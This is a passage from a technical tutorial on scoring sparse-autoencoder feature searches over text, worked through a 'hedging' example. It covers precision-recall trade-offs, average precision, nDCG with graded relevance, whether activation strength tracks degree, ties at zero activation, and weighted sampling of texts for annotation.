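$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

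Calculated from just the three thresholds and a last step at which the search returns everything, the AUPRC is about 0.47. At a prevalence of 0.2 per cent, it falls to about 0.16. An AUPRC is hard to interpret without the prevalence, because a feature that ranks texts at random scores roughly the prevalence. A score of 0.47 is far above chance when 2 per cent of texts are relevant, but would be below chance if half were. Average precision, which the next section covers, is closely related.

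### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what the searcher will do with the hits. Someone who needs twenty clear cases of hedging to train annotators should use the high threshold, because only 5 of its 50 hits are wrong and the 155 missed responses don't matter for this purpose. A team that plans to rewrite hedged answers and has time to read a few hundred might prefer the middle threshold, which yields 120 answers to rewrite out of 200 read.

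A full audit should find as many of the 200 relevant responses as possible. Lowering the threshold from the middle value to zero finds 40 more but adds 700 responses to read, or 17.5 for each additional relevant response. That is worthwhile if missing a response would be harmful, as it might be in a search for dangerous medical advice. Auditors must then look for the remaining 40 by another method, such as a second feature or a keyword search. If nobody will read the hits, false positives become the main problem. A team that automatically deleted every response with an activation above zero would lose 740 good ones.

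The searcher should choose the threshold on one set of judged texts and measure precision and recall on another. Suppose 24 of 30 judged hits are relevant, and two of the six irrelevant hits have activations just above the threshold. A slightly higher threshold removes only those two and raises precision from 0.80 to 0.86. Part of that gain is luck, because the irrelevant hits in the next batch will have different activations.

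Choosing the feature needs the same separation, and even more care, because there are usually thousands of candidates and a few will fit a small set of texts by chance. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* follows a rule from AxBench. For each concept, it scores every candidate region on the 144 training texts, keeps the best, and measures only that one on the test set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used test results when choosing some of its settings, which it calls "a slight leakage of test data". It defends this by saying that the choices followed trends across a large number of datasets, which someone testing one feature for one query doesn't have.

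A threshold must also mean the same thing on new data. Wu and colleagues rescale detection scores within each test set so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This doesn't affect AUC, but a single text with an unusually high score in a new dataset would change the raw score that a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to. Oikarinen and colleagues instead count a fixed share of inputs as active, such as the top 5 per cent. A search for hedging with this rule would return 500 of 10,000 responses, whether 200 or only 20 of the 10,000 hedge. A raw activation threshold avoids both problems, but the searcher should still check precision on the new dataset because prevalence may have changed.

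### When precision and recall swap names

Studies of explanations often swap the meanings of "precision" and "recall". In a search, the human judgement is the truth and the activation is a prediction of it, but a study that tests a feature's description usually treats the activation as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. Oikarinen and colleagues state this and call the choice between the two views arbitrary.

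They give the example of a neuron that activates only on pets. A neuron is one of a model's own built-in units, as opposed to an SAE feature. The dataset has six animal pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. Read as a search, the example gives these results:

| Query | Relevant pictures | Relevant hits, out of 3 | Search precision | Search recall | IoU |
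|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Oikarinen and colleagues report the same fractions with the names swapped. They give the description "animal" a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, because it predicts every activation but also predicts three that don't occur. For someone using the feature to search for animals, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, because every result is right but half the animals are missing. IoU and F1 are the same either way, because they count false positives and false negatives equally.

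For a searcher, the fraction a study reports is precision if the denominator counts the texts on which the feature is active, and recall if it counts the texts that fit the concept. The names alone don't show which one a study measures, because usage varies even among studies of the same kind. The most common human test of a description shows people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether the description fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises this test for measuring only recall, while Oikarinen and colleagues note that a 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues called the same quantity precision. To a searcher it is precision at a high threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, uses the words as a searcher would. It treats each SAE unit as a classifier for the known feature it matches best, and counts any activation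 above zero as a positive.

The swap affects one of the best-known results on neuron descriptions. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4-written descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on an earlier automatic test. They reported a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. They defined precision as the share of sentences fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall as the share of sentences activating the neuron that fit the description. In a search for the described concepts, the neurons would therefore have a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50 on these sentences.

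Some of the irrelevant hits were close to the opposite of the concept. One neuron with the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on big or major changes. The researchers read 100 descriptions with errors of this kind and found at least six cases involving opposites. Another neuron was supposed to respond to days of the week, but it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and missed some days that didn't follow "on".

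These figures don't predict how well a search would do on ordinary text, because the two constructed sets don't reflect how often each kind of sentence occurs there. Suppose a neuron is active on 13 of 20 sentences that fit. If the search also returns 13 sentences that don't fit, its precision is 0.50. If it returns 39 of them, its precision is 0.25, even though the neuron is the same. Recall also depends on how the sets were built, because a rare word or phrase counts as much as a common one.

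F1 can also look high on a set like this. When Huang and colleagues trained a weighted combination of 16 neurons with similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73, but a combination of 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Returning every sentence gives an F1 of 0.67 if half of them fit the description, whereas returning all 10,000 responses in the hedging example gives 0.04.

The study tested neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which SAEs are partly meant to separate. The result is a good reason to distrust neuron descriptions with high automatic scores, but it doesn't show how well SAE features would work for searching a modern dataset.

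### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which scores can tell a correct description from one that is too narrow or too broad. They started with neurons whose correct concept they knew and labels marking the inputs that have that concept. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the positive labels, as if the description were "dog" instead of "pet". In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, as if the description were "animal". A sound score should fall in both tests.

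Eighteen scores were tested on neurons from image models and two sizes of GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a 0-to-1 scale, for over 90 per cent of the neurons in every test. The five that passed were F1, IoU, AUPRC, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Pearson correlation measures how closely activations and labels rise and fall together, and cosine similarity is similar but doesn't subtract the averages first.

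Precision and recall each failed one of the tests, as the pets example suggests, and accuracy failed both. AUC failed the extra-labels test because it barely falls when a concept is rare, as the simulated neurons showed. If a concept appears in one input in a thousand, doubling its labels adds wrong labels to only about one in a thousand of the remaining inputs. Half the positive labels are then wrong, but the false positive rate stays tiny and AUC falls by less than 0.001. The fall is easy to see when the concept appears in one input in ten. SAE features are often active on a very small share of texts, so this weakness affects them.

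Correlation also failed when the researchers computed it on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs, a common way to save effort. Huang and colleagues had described a similar case, in which a neuron that activates only on "2000" can get a perfect score for the description "year 2000 and 2001" because a handful of random texts will almost never include "2001".

### From testing descriptions to testing features

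These tests keep the neuron fixed and vary the concept, whereas a search test keeps the query fixed and evaluates a feature. The results still apply to search once the errors are described in search terms. Removing half the labels makes many hits count as irrelevant, so the missing-labels test shows whether a score falls when a feature is too broad for the query. Adding labels makes texts that the neuron misses count as relevant, so the extra-labels test shows whether a score falls when a feature is too narrow.

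The scores need their search names as well. Oikarinen and colleagues use "AUC" and "AUPRC" for versions that treat the activation as the truth. The versions a searcher would use appear in their results as "Inverse AUC" and "Inverse AUPRC". The table gives the share of real neurons for which each score fell, averaged over eight sets of neurons:

| Score, as a searcher would name it | Name in the study | Feature too broad | Feature too narrow |
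|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% |

The searcher's AUC is therefore unreliable for features that are too broad. Suppose one feature is equally active on all 200 hedging responses and on nothing else, while a second is equally active on those 200 and on 200 irrelevant ones. The first scores 1 on precision, F1 and AUC. The second has a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, but its AUC is still 0.99. A third feature that is active on just 100 of the hedging responses, and on nothing else, also has an F1 of 0.67, but its AUC is 0.75. An evaluator who used AUC to choose between the second and third features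 would strongly prefer the second, even though half the texts it returns are irrelevant.

The searcher's AUPRC did well on real neurons, but Oikarinen and colleagues classify it as borderline. It failed on simulated neurons when the concept appeared in almost half the inputs. Few people need a search tool for a property that common, so this failure matters little here.

Researchers studying explanations of features have to choose a description, and a score that ignores one kind of error will favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. A searcher has already fixed the query and may have good reason to care about only one kind of error. For example, precision alone is a sensible measure for someone who wants twenty relevant examples. It is misleading for choosing among thousands of features for an audit, because a feature that returned only three texts, all relevant, would get a perfect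 score however many other relevant texts it missed.

Correlation and cosine similarity passed, and in a second experiment they were the best at matching neurons to their known concepts. But neither measures how well a search with a threshold performs. If a feature has an activation of 10 on half of the 200 hedging responses, 2 on the other half and zero on everything else, a threshold of 1 gives a perfect search, yet the correlation is only 0.83. Cosine similarity also became far worse at matching neurons to concepts when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one image model, although adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of the inputs.

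The problem with rare concepts follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to SAE features as much as to neurons. The percentages for real neurons are less general because, for language models, the study used only output neurons that predict one of 500 common tokens, and a program can check the correct token in the text. Labels for a concept like hedging come from people, who sometimes disagree, and their mistakes can change which texts count as relevant before anyone computes a score.

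## How should ranked results and degrees of relevance be scored?

Precision and recall at a threshold treat all hits alike, but a searcher who reads a ranked list from the top also cares about the order of the hits. Annotators can also record degrees of relevance, such as whether a response hedges heavily or only a little.

### Precision at k and average precision

Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* texts that are relevant. If $rel_i$ is 1 when the text at rank *i* is relevant and 0 when it is not, then

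$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i$$

Precision at *k* suits someone who will read only the first *k* results. It is unaffected by the order of those results, and its maximum depends on how many relevant texts exist. In a search for hedging, if only 20 of 10,000 responses hedge, precision at 50 can't exceed 0.40.

Average precision (AP) takes the precision at the rank of each relevant text and averages the results:

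$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P@k \cdot rel_k$$

Here *N* is the number of texts in the ranking and *R* is the number of relevant texts in the whole dataset, including any that the search misses. Each relevant text raises recall by 1/*R*, so AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, computed with one step per text.

Suppose a dataset contains only five responses, graded from 0 (no hedging) to 3 (severe hedging). A feature ranks them so that their grades, from the top, are 3, 1, 0, 2, 0. AP needs a yes or no for each text, so the evaluator has to decide which grades count as relevant:

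| Grades that count as relevant | Ranks of the relevant texts | P@3 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.67 | (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 4 | 0.33 | (1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75 |
| 3 only | 1 | 0.33 | 1 / 1 = 1.00 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but as the cut gets stricter, AP first falls and then rises to a perfect score, because only one text counts as relevant under the strictest cut and it is ranked first. An AP computed from graded judgements means little unless the evaluator states the cut. An evaluator who chose the cut after seeing the scores could easily make a feature look better than it is.

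Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over a set of queries *Q*:

$$MAP = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} AP(q)$$

Every query has equal weight in the mean, which can hide large differences between queries. On user prompts, for example, Jiang and colleagues' feature search had an average precision of 0.90 for requests to summarise a text and 0.11 for requests to tell a story. A searcher with one query in mind needs the individual scores as well as the mean.

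The same change can also affect MAP and precision at *k* very differently. When Jiang and colleagues had a language model reorder the top 50 results for chatbot responses, mean precision at 10 rose from 0.76 to 0.88, but MAP rose only from 0.42 to 0.43. Reordering the top 50 can't move up relevant texts ranked below them, which still count towards AP. The change would help someone who wants ten good examples but would hardly help an auditor looking for every case.

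### Scoring degrees with nDCG

Normalised discounted cumulated gain (nDCG) uses the grades directly. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) developed it in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* because a search that found excellent documents could get the same score as one that found barely relevant ones. At TREC, a document needed only one sentence on the topic to count as relevant.

Each text contributes a gain, which in the simplest version is its grade. The measure then divides the gain by a discount that grows with rank. In the form that is now common,

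$$DCG@k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad nDCG@k = \frac{DCG@k}{IDCG@k}$$

where $g_i$ is the gain of the text at rank *i*, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ranking. For the five responses, the calculation is:

| Rank | Discount | Grade | Grade ÷ discount | Ideal grade | Ideal grade ÷ discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.26 |
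| 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4.49 | | 4.76 |

The nDCG is 4.49 / 4.76, or 0.94. The feature loses a little because the grade-2 response comes fourth instead of second.

As Järvelin and Kekäläinen stress, the ideal ranking must draw on every relevant text in the dataset, not only those the search returned. Suppose the feature doesn't activate on a sixth response, also of grade 3. The ideal grades become 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, and nDCG over the first five ranks drops to 0.71. Building the ideal ranking from only the five returned texts would still give 0.94.

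Later results are discounted because searchers are less likely to reach a text far down the list. Järvelin and Kekäläinen attribute this to limited time and effort, and to what the searcher has already learned from earlier documents. Dividing by the rank itself would be too steep, since almost nothing after the first few texts would count. Their original formula uses a gentler discount, dividing by $\log_2 i$ at rank $i$, so a document at rank 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value.

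The original formula leaves the first two ranks undiscounted, because $\log_2 2$ is 1, and it gives the five responses an nDCG of 0.89. Järvelin and Kekäläinen let the base of the logarithm vary, with base 2 for an impatient searcher and base 10 for a persistent one. In base 10, the first ten texts all count in full, so any order of the five responses would score 1.00. Anyone reporting an nDCG should therefore state the formula with it.

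In some uses of feature search, nobody reads down the list of results. A team that puts the first 500 hits straight into a training set gets as much value from the 400th text as from the fourth. For that team, it makes more sense to use undiscounted gain, or to calculate precision and recall separately for each grade, as Järvelin and Kekäläinen had proposed in earlier work.

### How much is each grade worth?

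Using the grades 0 to 3 as gains assumes that a severe case is worth three mild ones. Järvelin and Kekäläinen admit that any such values are "inherently quite arbitrary", but argue that treating all relevant documents as equal is arbitrary too, and less justified. The choice can decide which search wins. Here is the ranking from above beside a second one, which returns the three relevant responses first but puts the best of them second:

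| Gains for grades 0, 1, 2, 3 | nDCG of 3, 1, 0, 2, 0 | nDCG of 2, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Järvelin and Kekäläinen saw the same thing with real searches. They rescored five TREC entries on 20 topics, using the first and last sets of gains in the table. Without a discount, entry E came first under both sets. With the discount, entry D overtook it, by 0.335 to 0.331 when all relevant documents were worth the same and by 0.279 to 0.247 when the best were worth a hundred times the weakest. The differences between D and E were not statistically significant, and Järvelin and Kekäläinen say that 20 topics is a small number. They recommend trying several sets of gains, from flat to steep. If one feature scores higher than another under all of them, the choice of gains doesn't affect which of the two ranks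 higher.

### Collecting degrees from annotators

Assessors usually grade relevance on a short scale with a written definition for each grade. For Järvelin and Kekäläinen's data, six master's students regraded documents from 38 TREC topics on a four-point scale. A marginally relevant document only points to the topic. A fairly relevant one contains more information than the topic statement but isn't exhaustive, and a highly relevant one covers the topic's themes exhaustively.

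Of the 2,772 documents that TREC had accepted as relevant, the students judged 25 per cent irrelevant, 36 per cent marginal, 26 per cent fairly relevant and 13 per cent highly relevant. TREC's yes-or-no standard, with its low threshold, had therefore grouped many weak documents with a few excellent ones. Järvelin and Kekäläinen consider the new grades reliable because the students also rejected 94 per cent of a sample of documents that TREC had rejected. But those are mostly easy cases, and agreement on them doesn't show that people can tell fairly relevant documents from highly relevant ones.

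Anchors about coverage of a topic are no use for a property such as hedging. The team that wants to rewrite vague answers could use these instead:

- 0: The response gives the answer plainly.
- 1: Only an aside hedges.
- 2: The main answer is weaker than it should be, but a reader can still tell what it is.
- 3: The response gives no answer, although a plain one exists.

Researchers have used different numbers of grades. *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues, 2017) lists TREC scales with three, four and six grades. It also cites a 1999 study by Tang and colleagues, in which psychology students judging library records felt most confident with seven grades, and a broader 1980 survey that found no number suitable for every situation. Confidence is a weak reason to choose a scale, because confident judges can still disagree.

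Grades of this kind are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them are not. Magnitude estimation, a method from research on sensations such as brightness and loudness, is meant to measure those distances. Annotators can give each item any positive number, and an item that seems half as strong as the previous one gets half the number.

Maddalena and colleagues had paid online workers use numbers to score the relevance of 4,269 documents across 18 TREC topics, and collected more than 50,000 judgements. Workers first practised by giving numbers to three lines of different lengths. They then read a topic, answered a question to check their understanding, and judged eight documents one at a time, giving a number and a short reason for each.

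On average, the workers' numbers put documents in the same order as experts' grades. Maddalena and colleagues then used the numbers as gains in nDCG, so that the judges decided how much better one document was than another. This changed the ranking of search systems substantially, especially near the top, partly because people differed over how much a given difference in relevance matters. The method therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of gains with judges' opinions, but the judges don't agree on a single set of gains. For a test of one feature, the extra training and checking are probably worthwhile only if the exact size of the differences in relevance matters.

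A third method is pairwise preference, in which annotators choose the better example of two texts. One argument for it is Järvelin and Kekäläinen's remark that it is often easy to say which of two documents is more relevant, but hard to say by how much. However, it requires more decisions. A hundred texts form 4,950 pairs, although an efficient sorting method needs fewer than 600 comparisons if the annotators are consistent. Preferences also give no absolute level, so the text ranked first among a hundred plain answers may not hedge at all. Including a few texts with agreed grades would fix the level. To choose between methods, an evaluator could run a small trial and record the quantities Yang used to compare sets of relevance judgements in *Improving the Reliability and Robustness of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, including speed, inconsistency, accuracy and which method workers preferred.

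### Does stronger activation mean a better example?

Ranking by activation assumes that a text with an activation of 8 is a better result than one with an activation of 4. An SAE's training doesn't guarantee this. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature by the presence or absence of a single concept, with no mention of degree. Jiang and colleagues reduce each activation to a yes or no when grouping similar texts, but use its full value when ranking texts for a query.

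The AI company Anthropic ran an early test of what activation strength means. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. They picked four features with simple descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature, they took about 1,000 activations above zero and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the description fitted the text. A score of 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the activating words, and 0 that it was irrelevant to the whole passage.

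Strong activations nearly always matched the feature's description, and weaker ones matched it less well. The bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature's weak activations included instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

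Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why weaker activations score lower. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond most to central examples and less to related ideas. The SAE may also separate concepts imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. All of these predict the same pattern, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

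The scale also measures something different from relevance to a searcher. A passage about the bridge gets only 1 if the relevant part is far from the highlighted words, although a searcher would accept the whole text. The scores also depend on the description. For a query about San Francisco landmarks, many passages that weakly activate the bridge feature would be good results. The four features were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so the pattern may be less clear for a concept like hedging.

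Grades could also rise with activation because of max-pooling, since longer texts have more chances of a high peak, or because a word has several senses. Suppose a hedging feature has an activation of about 2 on "you may enter" and about 6 on "it may be true". Grades would rise with activation across all the texts, even if, among those using the second sense, higher activation didn't mean worse hedging.

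### How to test it

The simplest test is to divide the activations above zero into bands, have annotators grade texts from each band without seeing the activations, and compare the mean grades. The results should also include the number of texts in each band, because excellent grades are less impressive in a band that holds only 0.4 per cent of the activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online post, criticized Anthropic for showing examples from evenly spaced intervals without saying what fraction of activations each contained.

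The mean grade can't separate degree from certainty. Here are invented results for two features, with 100 graded texts in each band:

| Activation | Mean grade, both features | First feature: texts with grades 0, 1, 2, 3 | Second feature: texts with grades 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.2 | 10, 60, 30, 0 | 60, 0, 0, 40 |
| Middle | 1.8 | 0, 30, 60, 10 | 40, 0, 0, 60 |
| Strong | 2.7 | 0, 0, 30, 70 | 10, 0, 0, 90 |

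The first feature activates more strongly on worse hedging. Responses are more likely to hedge when the second feature activates more strongly, but the hedging is equally bad in every band. Ranking by activation helps in both cases, but a high threshold would exclude many excellent examples for someone searching with the second feature, including 40 of the 100 graded texts in the weak band. Reporting how many texts got each grade shows this difference and avoids treating ordinal grades as evenly spaced numbers.

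A rank correlation summarises the relationship between activation and grade without bands. Spearman's version replaces activations and grades with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between them. Kendall's compares how often activation and grade put a pair of texts in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. The evaluator should calculate the correlation once for all activating texts and once for only those graded 1 or higher. If the first correlation is clearly positive and the second is near zero, activation tracks whether the property is present better than how strong it is. Both calculations should exclude texts with zero activation, because otherwise the correlation would mostly reflect the difference between active and inactive texts.

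The evaluator can check for an effect of length by repeating the calculation among texts of similar length. Controlling for the number of hedging passages would be a mistake, because a response that hedges ten times may deserve a higher grade. For words with several senses, annotators can record which sense is used, and the evaluator can calculate the correlation separately for each sense.

Pairwise preference is a more direct test. Annotators see one relevant text from the strong band and one from the weak band, in random order, and choose the one that hedges more. If they choose the strong-band text about half the time, the searcher can't use activation to judge how much a relevant text hedges.

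### When most texts are tied at zero

SAE features are sparse, so most texts have an activation of exactly zero. AP needs a separate rank for each text, but the feature doesn't order the texts tied at zero. In the running example, 40 of the 200 hedging responses are tied at zero with 9,060 irrelevant ones. The order of the tied texts changes AP by less than 0.04 here, because the other 160 hedging responses rank above them.

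The effect is far greater for a narrow feature. Suppose another feature activates on 40 of the 200 hedging responses and on nothing else. Its AP depends on what happens to the remaining 9,960 texts:

| Treatment of the texts at zero | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Relevant texts come first | 1.00 |
| Random order, on average | 0.23 |
| All tied texts enter as a single step | 0.22 |
| Relevant texts come last | 0.21 |
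| The ranking stops, and missed texts add nothing | 0.20 |

The perfect score can happen by accident. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, and someone who builds a test set may save the relevant texts first. A feature that activates on only a fifth of the relevant texts then gets an AP of 1.00 because of the file's order. Shuffling the texts before sorting prevents this, but treating the tied texts as a single step in the AP calculation is better because it gives the same answer every time. The evaluator should also report the share of relevant texts with zero activation, which is 80 per cent for this feature.

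Precision at *k* and nDCG have the same problem when *k* is larger than the number of activating texts. The narrow feature fills only 40 of the first 50 places, so its precision at 50 could range from 0.80 to 1.00, depending on which texts fill the other 10.

Embedding search rarely produces ties, because nearly every text has a slightly different similarity to the query. It can therefore gain some AP from texts far down the list, where a single feature leaves texts tied. This advantage is fair when the user needs high recall, but precision at 20 is a better comparison for someone who will read only the first 20 texts.

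### What changes when several features are added together

In a weighted sum, a text stays at zero only if every weighted feature is at zero, so adding features can shorten the block of texts tied at zero. The reduction depends on how much the features overlap. Suppose five features each activate on 40 of the 200 hedging responses. If each responds to a different kind of hedging, with no overlap, together they cover all 200. If they overlap only as much as expected by chance, they cover about 134. If they all activate on the same 40 responses, the combined score still covers only those 40.

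The top three features for Jiang and colleagues' loop query had almost identical descriptions, all about a model stuck in repetition, so they may cover many of the same texts. Summing features also brings in more irrelevant texts. If each of the five features also activates on 98 responses that don't hedge, between 98 and 490 of those responses get a total score above zero, depending on how much the features overlap.

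Ties may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues got poor results at their lowest temperature, where one feature has nearly all the weight. But even a tiny weight on a second feature is enough to break ties, so the imprecise descriptions they blamed may matter more. Higher temperatures worked better for chatbot responses and for the Pile, a large collection of mixed texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE, which was trained on chat data, had learned more good features to combine for such texts.

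If activations are summed across three equally weighted features, a response with activations of 3, 3 and 2 scores higher than one with a single activation of 6, although the second may be the clearer case of hedging. Features also have different typical ranges, so one that often reaches 20 will affect the sum far more than one that rarely exceeds 2. Dividing each feature's activation by a high value that it reaches on separate texts puts the features on a similar scale. The summed score still needs to be tested against the grades, because it may not track degree even when a single feature's activation does.

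## Which texts should annotators see across the activation range?

The counts in the hedging example came from annotators who judged all 10,000 responses. An evaluator who can pay for only a few hundred judgements must choose which texts to show annotators, and that choice determines which scores the evaluator can estimate from the judgements.

Judging only the texts with the highest activations requires the least annotation. If 45 of the top 50 texts hedge, precision at that threshold is 0.90, but this gives no information about recall, which also depends on how many relevant texts have lower activations. Recall would be 1.00 if those 45 were the only hedging texts in the dataset, 0.23 if there were 200, and 0.02 if there were 2,000. The precision figure also doesn't apply to lower thresholds.

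### Ways of choosing the texts

The three thresholds from the running example divide the dataset into four strata, or bands of activation:

| Stratum | Texts | Relevant texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 45 |
| Middle | 150 | 75 |
| Weak | 700 | 40 |
| Zero | 9,100 | 40 |

A uniform random sample is the simplest design that covers all of them. It needs no weights, but 200 random texts would include only about four that hedge, and probably just one from the strong stratum. The other designs look harder where relevant texts are common:

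| Design | Biased without weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top *k* only | Weights can't help | No information below rank *k* |
| Top *k* plus random texts | Yes | Few judgements in the middle of the range |
| Equal numbers per band | Yes | Few judgements at zero, where most texts are |
| In proportion to activation | Yes | Never selects a text with zero activation |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Needs a good guess about which texts matter |

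Adding random texts to the top hits gives a misleading estimate of recall if the evaluator simply counts the relevant texts in the combined sample. If the sample contains the 50 strong texts and 50 random ones from the other 9,950, the random half will contain about 0.8 relevant texts on average. Nearly all the relevant texts in the sample are then strong hits, so recall at the high threshold appears to be about 0.98 instead of 0.23.

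Such a mixture also made correlation fail the extra-labels test run by Oikarinen and colleagues. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and 25 random ones, the score fell, as it should, for only 60 per cent of real neurons, compared with 99.9 per cent on the full data.

Equal samples from each activation band may need weights, depending on how the evaluator draws the bands. Bands of equal width, such as activations from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, usually hold very different numbers of texts. Deciles each hold a tenth of the activating texts, so equal samples from them represent those texts fairly without weights. The research group EleutherAI uses deciles to test descriptions of features, and adds twenty random texts on which the feature is inactive. Estimating recall requires a separate weight for those twenty, since inactive texts far outnumber activating ones.

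Sampling in proportion to activation makes a text with an activation of 8 four times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 2. Weights can correct for this among activating texts, but not for texts with zero activation, which are never selected. Drawing some of the sample uniformly from the whole dataset gives those texts a chance to appear.

### Weighting the judgements

With strata, the estimated number of relevant texts is

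$$\hat{R} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{r_h}{n_h}$$

where $N_h$ is the number of texts in stratum *h*, $n_h$ is the number that annotators judged, and $r_h$ is the number they found relevant. Each stratum's size multiplies the relevant share of its sample, and the results are added up. Here is a typical outcome with 50 judgements per stratum:

| Stratum | Texts | Judged | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant | True number |
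|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Middle | 150 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Weak | 700 | 50 | 3 | 42 | 40 |
| Zero | 9,100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 73 | 162 | 200 |

The same 200 judgements give very different scores with and without the weights:

| Threshold | Precision, unweighted | Precision, weighted | True precision | Recall, unweighted | Recall, weighted | True recall |
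|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Weighting removes almost all of the error in precision and brings recall much closer to its true value. The remaining error in recall comes almost entirely from the zero stratum, where this sample happened to contain no relevant texts.

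When each text has its own chance of selection, the weights apply to single texts instead of strata. If $q_i$ is the probability of picking text *i* on each of *n* independent draws, and $rel_i$ is 1 for a relevant text and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{rel_i}{q_i}$$

An evaluator therefore has to record the selection probabilities when drawing the sample, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the judged texts alone.

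Dividing judgements equally among strata is rarely the best choice. The most efficient split for estimating the total number of relevant texts gives each stratum judgements in proportion to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $N_h$ is the number of texts in the stratum and $p_h$ is the share that are relevant. In the running example, about 70 per cent of the judgements would go to the zero stratum and only 2 per cent to the strong one. The relevant shares are unknown, so the evaluator needs a small pilot sample to estimate them roughly. An evaluator who cares mainly about precision at a high threshold would do better to judge every strong hit instead.

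### The texts with zero activation

To see how much trouble the zero stratum causes by itself, assume that annotators have judged all 900 activating texts and found the 160 relevant ones. They then judge a random 50 of the 9,100 texts with zero activation, 40 of which are relevant. The chance of finding none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{40}{9{,}100}\right)^{50} \approx 0.80$$

In four out of five samples, annotators find no relevant texts, so the estimated number of missed texts is zero and estimated recall is 1.00. In about 18 per cent of samples, they find one. That text stands for 9,100 / 50 = 182 texts, so estimated recall drops to 160 / 342, or 0.47. Finding two would reduce it to 0.31. The estimated number of missed texts is right on average over many samples, but no single sample of 50 can give a recall close to the true value of 0.80.

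A confidence bound keeps the evaluator from mistaking a sample with no relevant texts for proof of perfect recall. If *n* random texts contain no relevant ones, the 95 per cent upper bound on the relevant share is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly 3/*n*. For 50 texts the bound is 5.8 per cent, which would mean 529 missed texts and a recall of 0.23, so the sample is compatible with any recall from 0.23 to 1.00.

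| Texts judged at zero activation | Chance of finding none of the 40 | Lowest plausible recall if none are found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0.23 |
| 200 | 41% | 0.54 |
| 500 | 11% | 0.75 |
| 680 | 5% | 0.80 |
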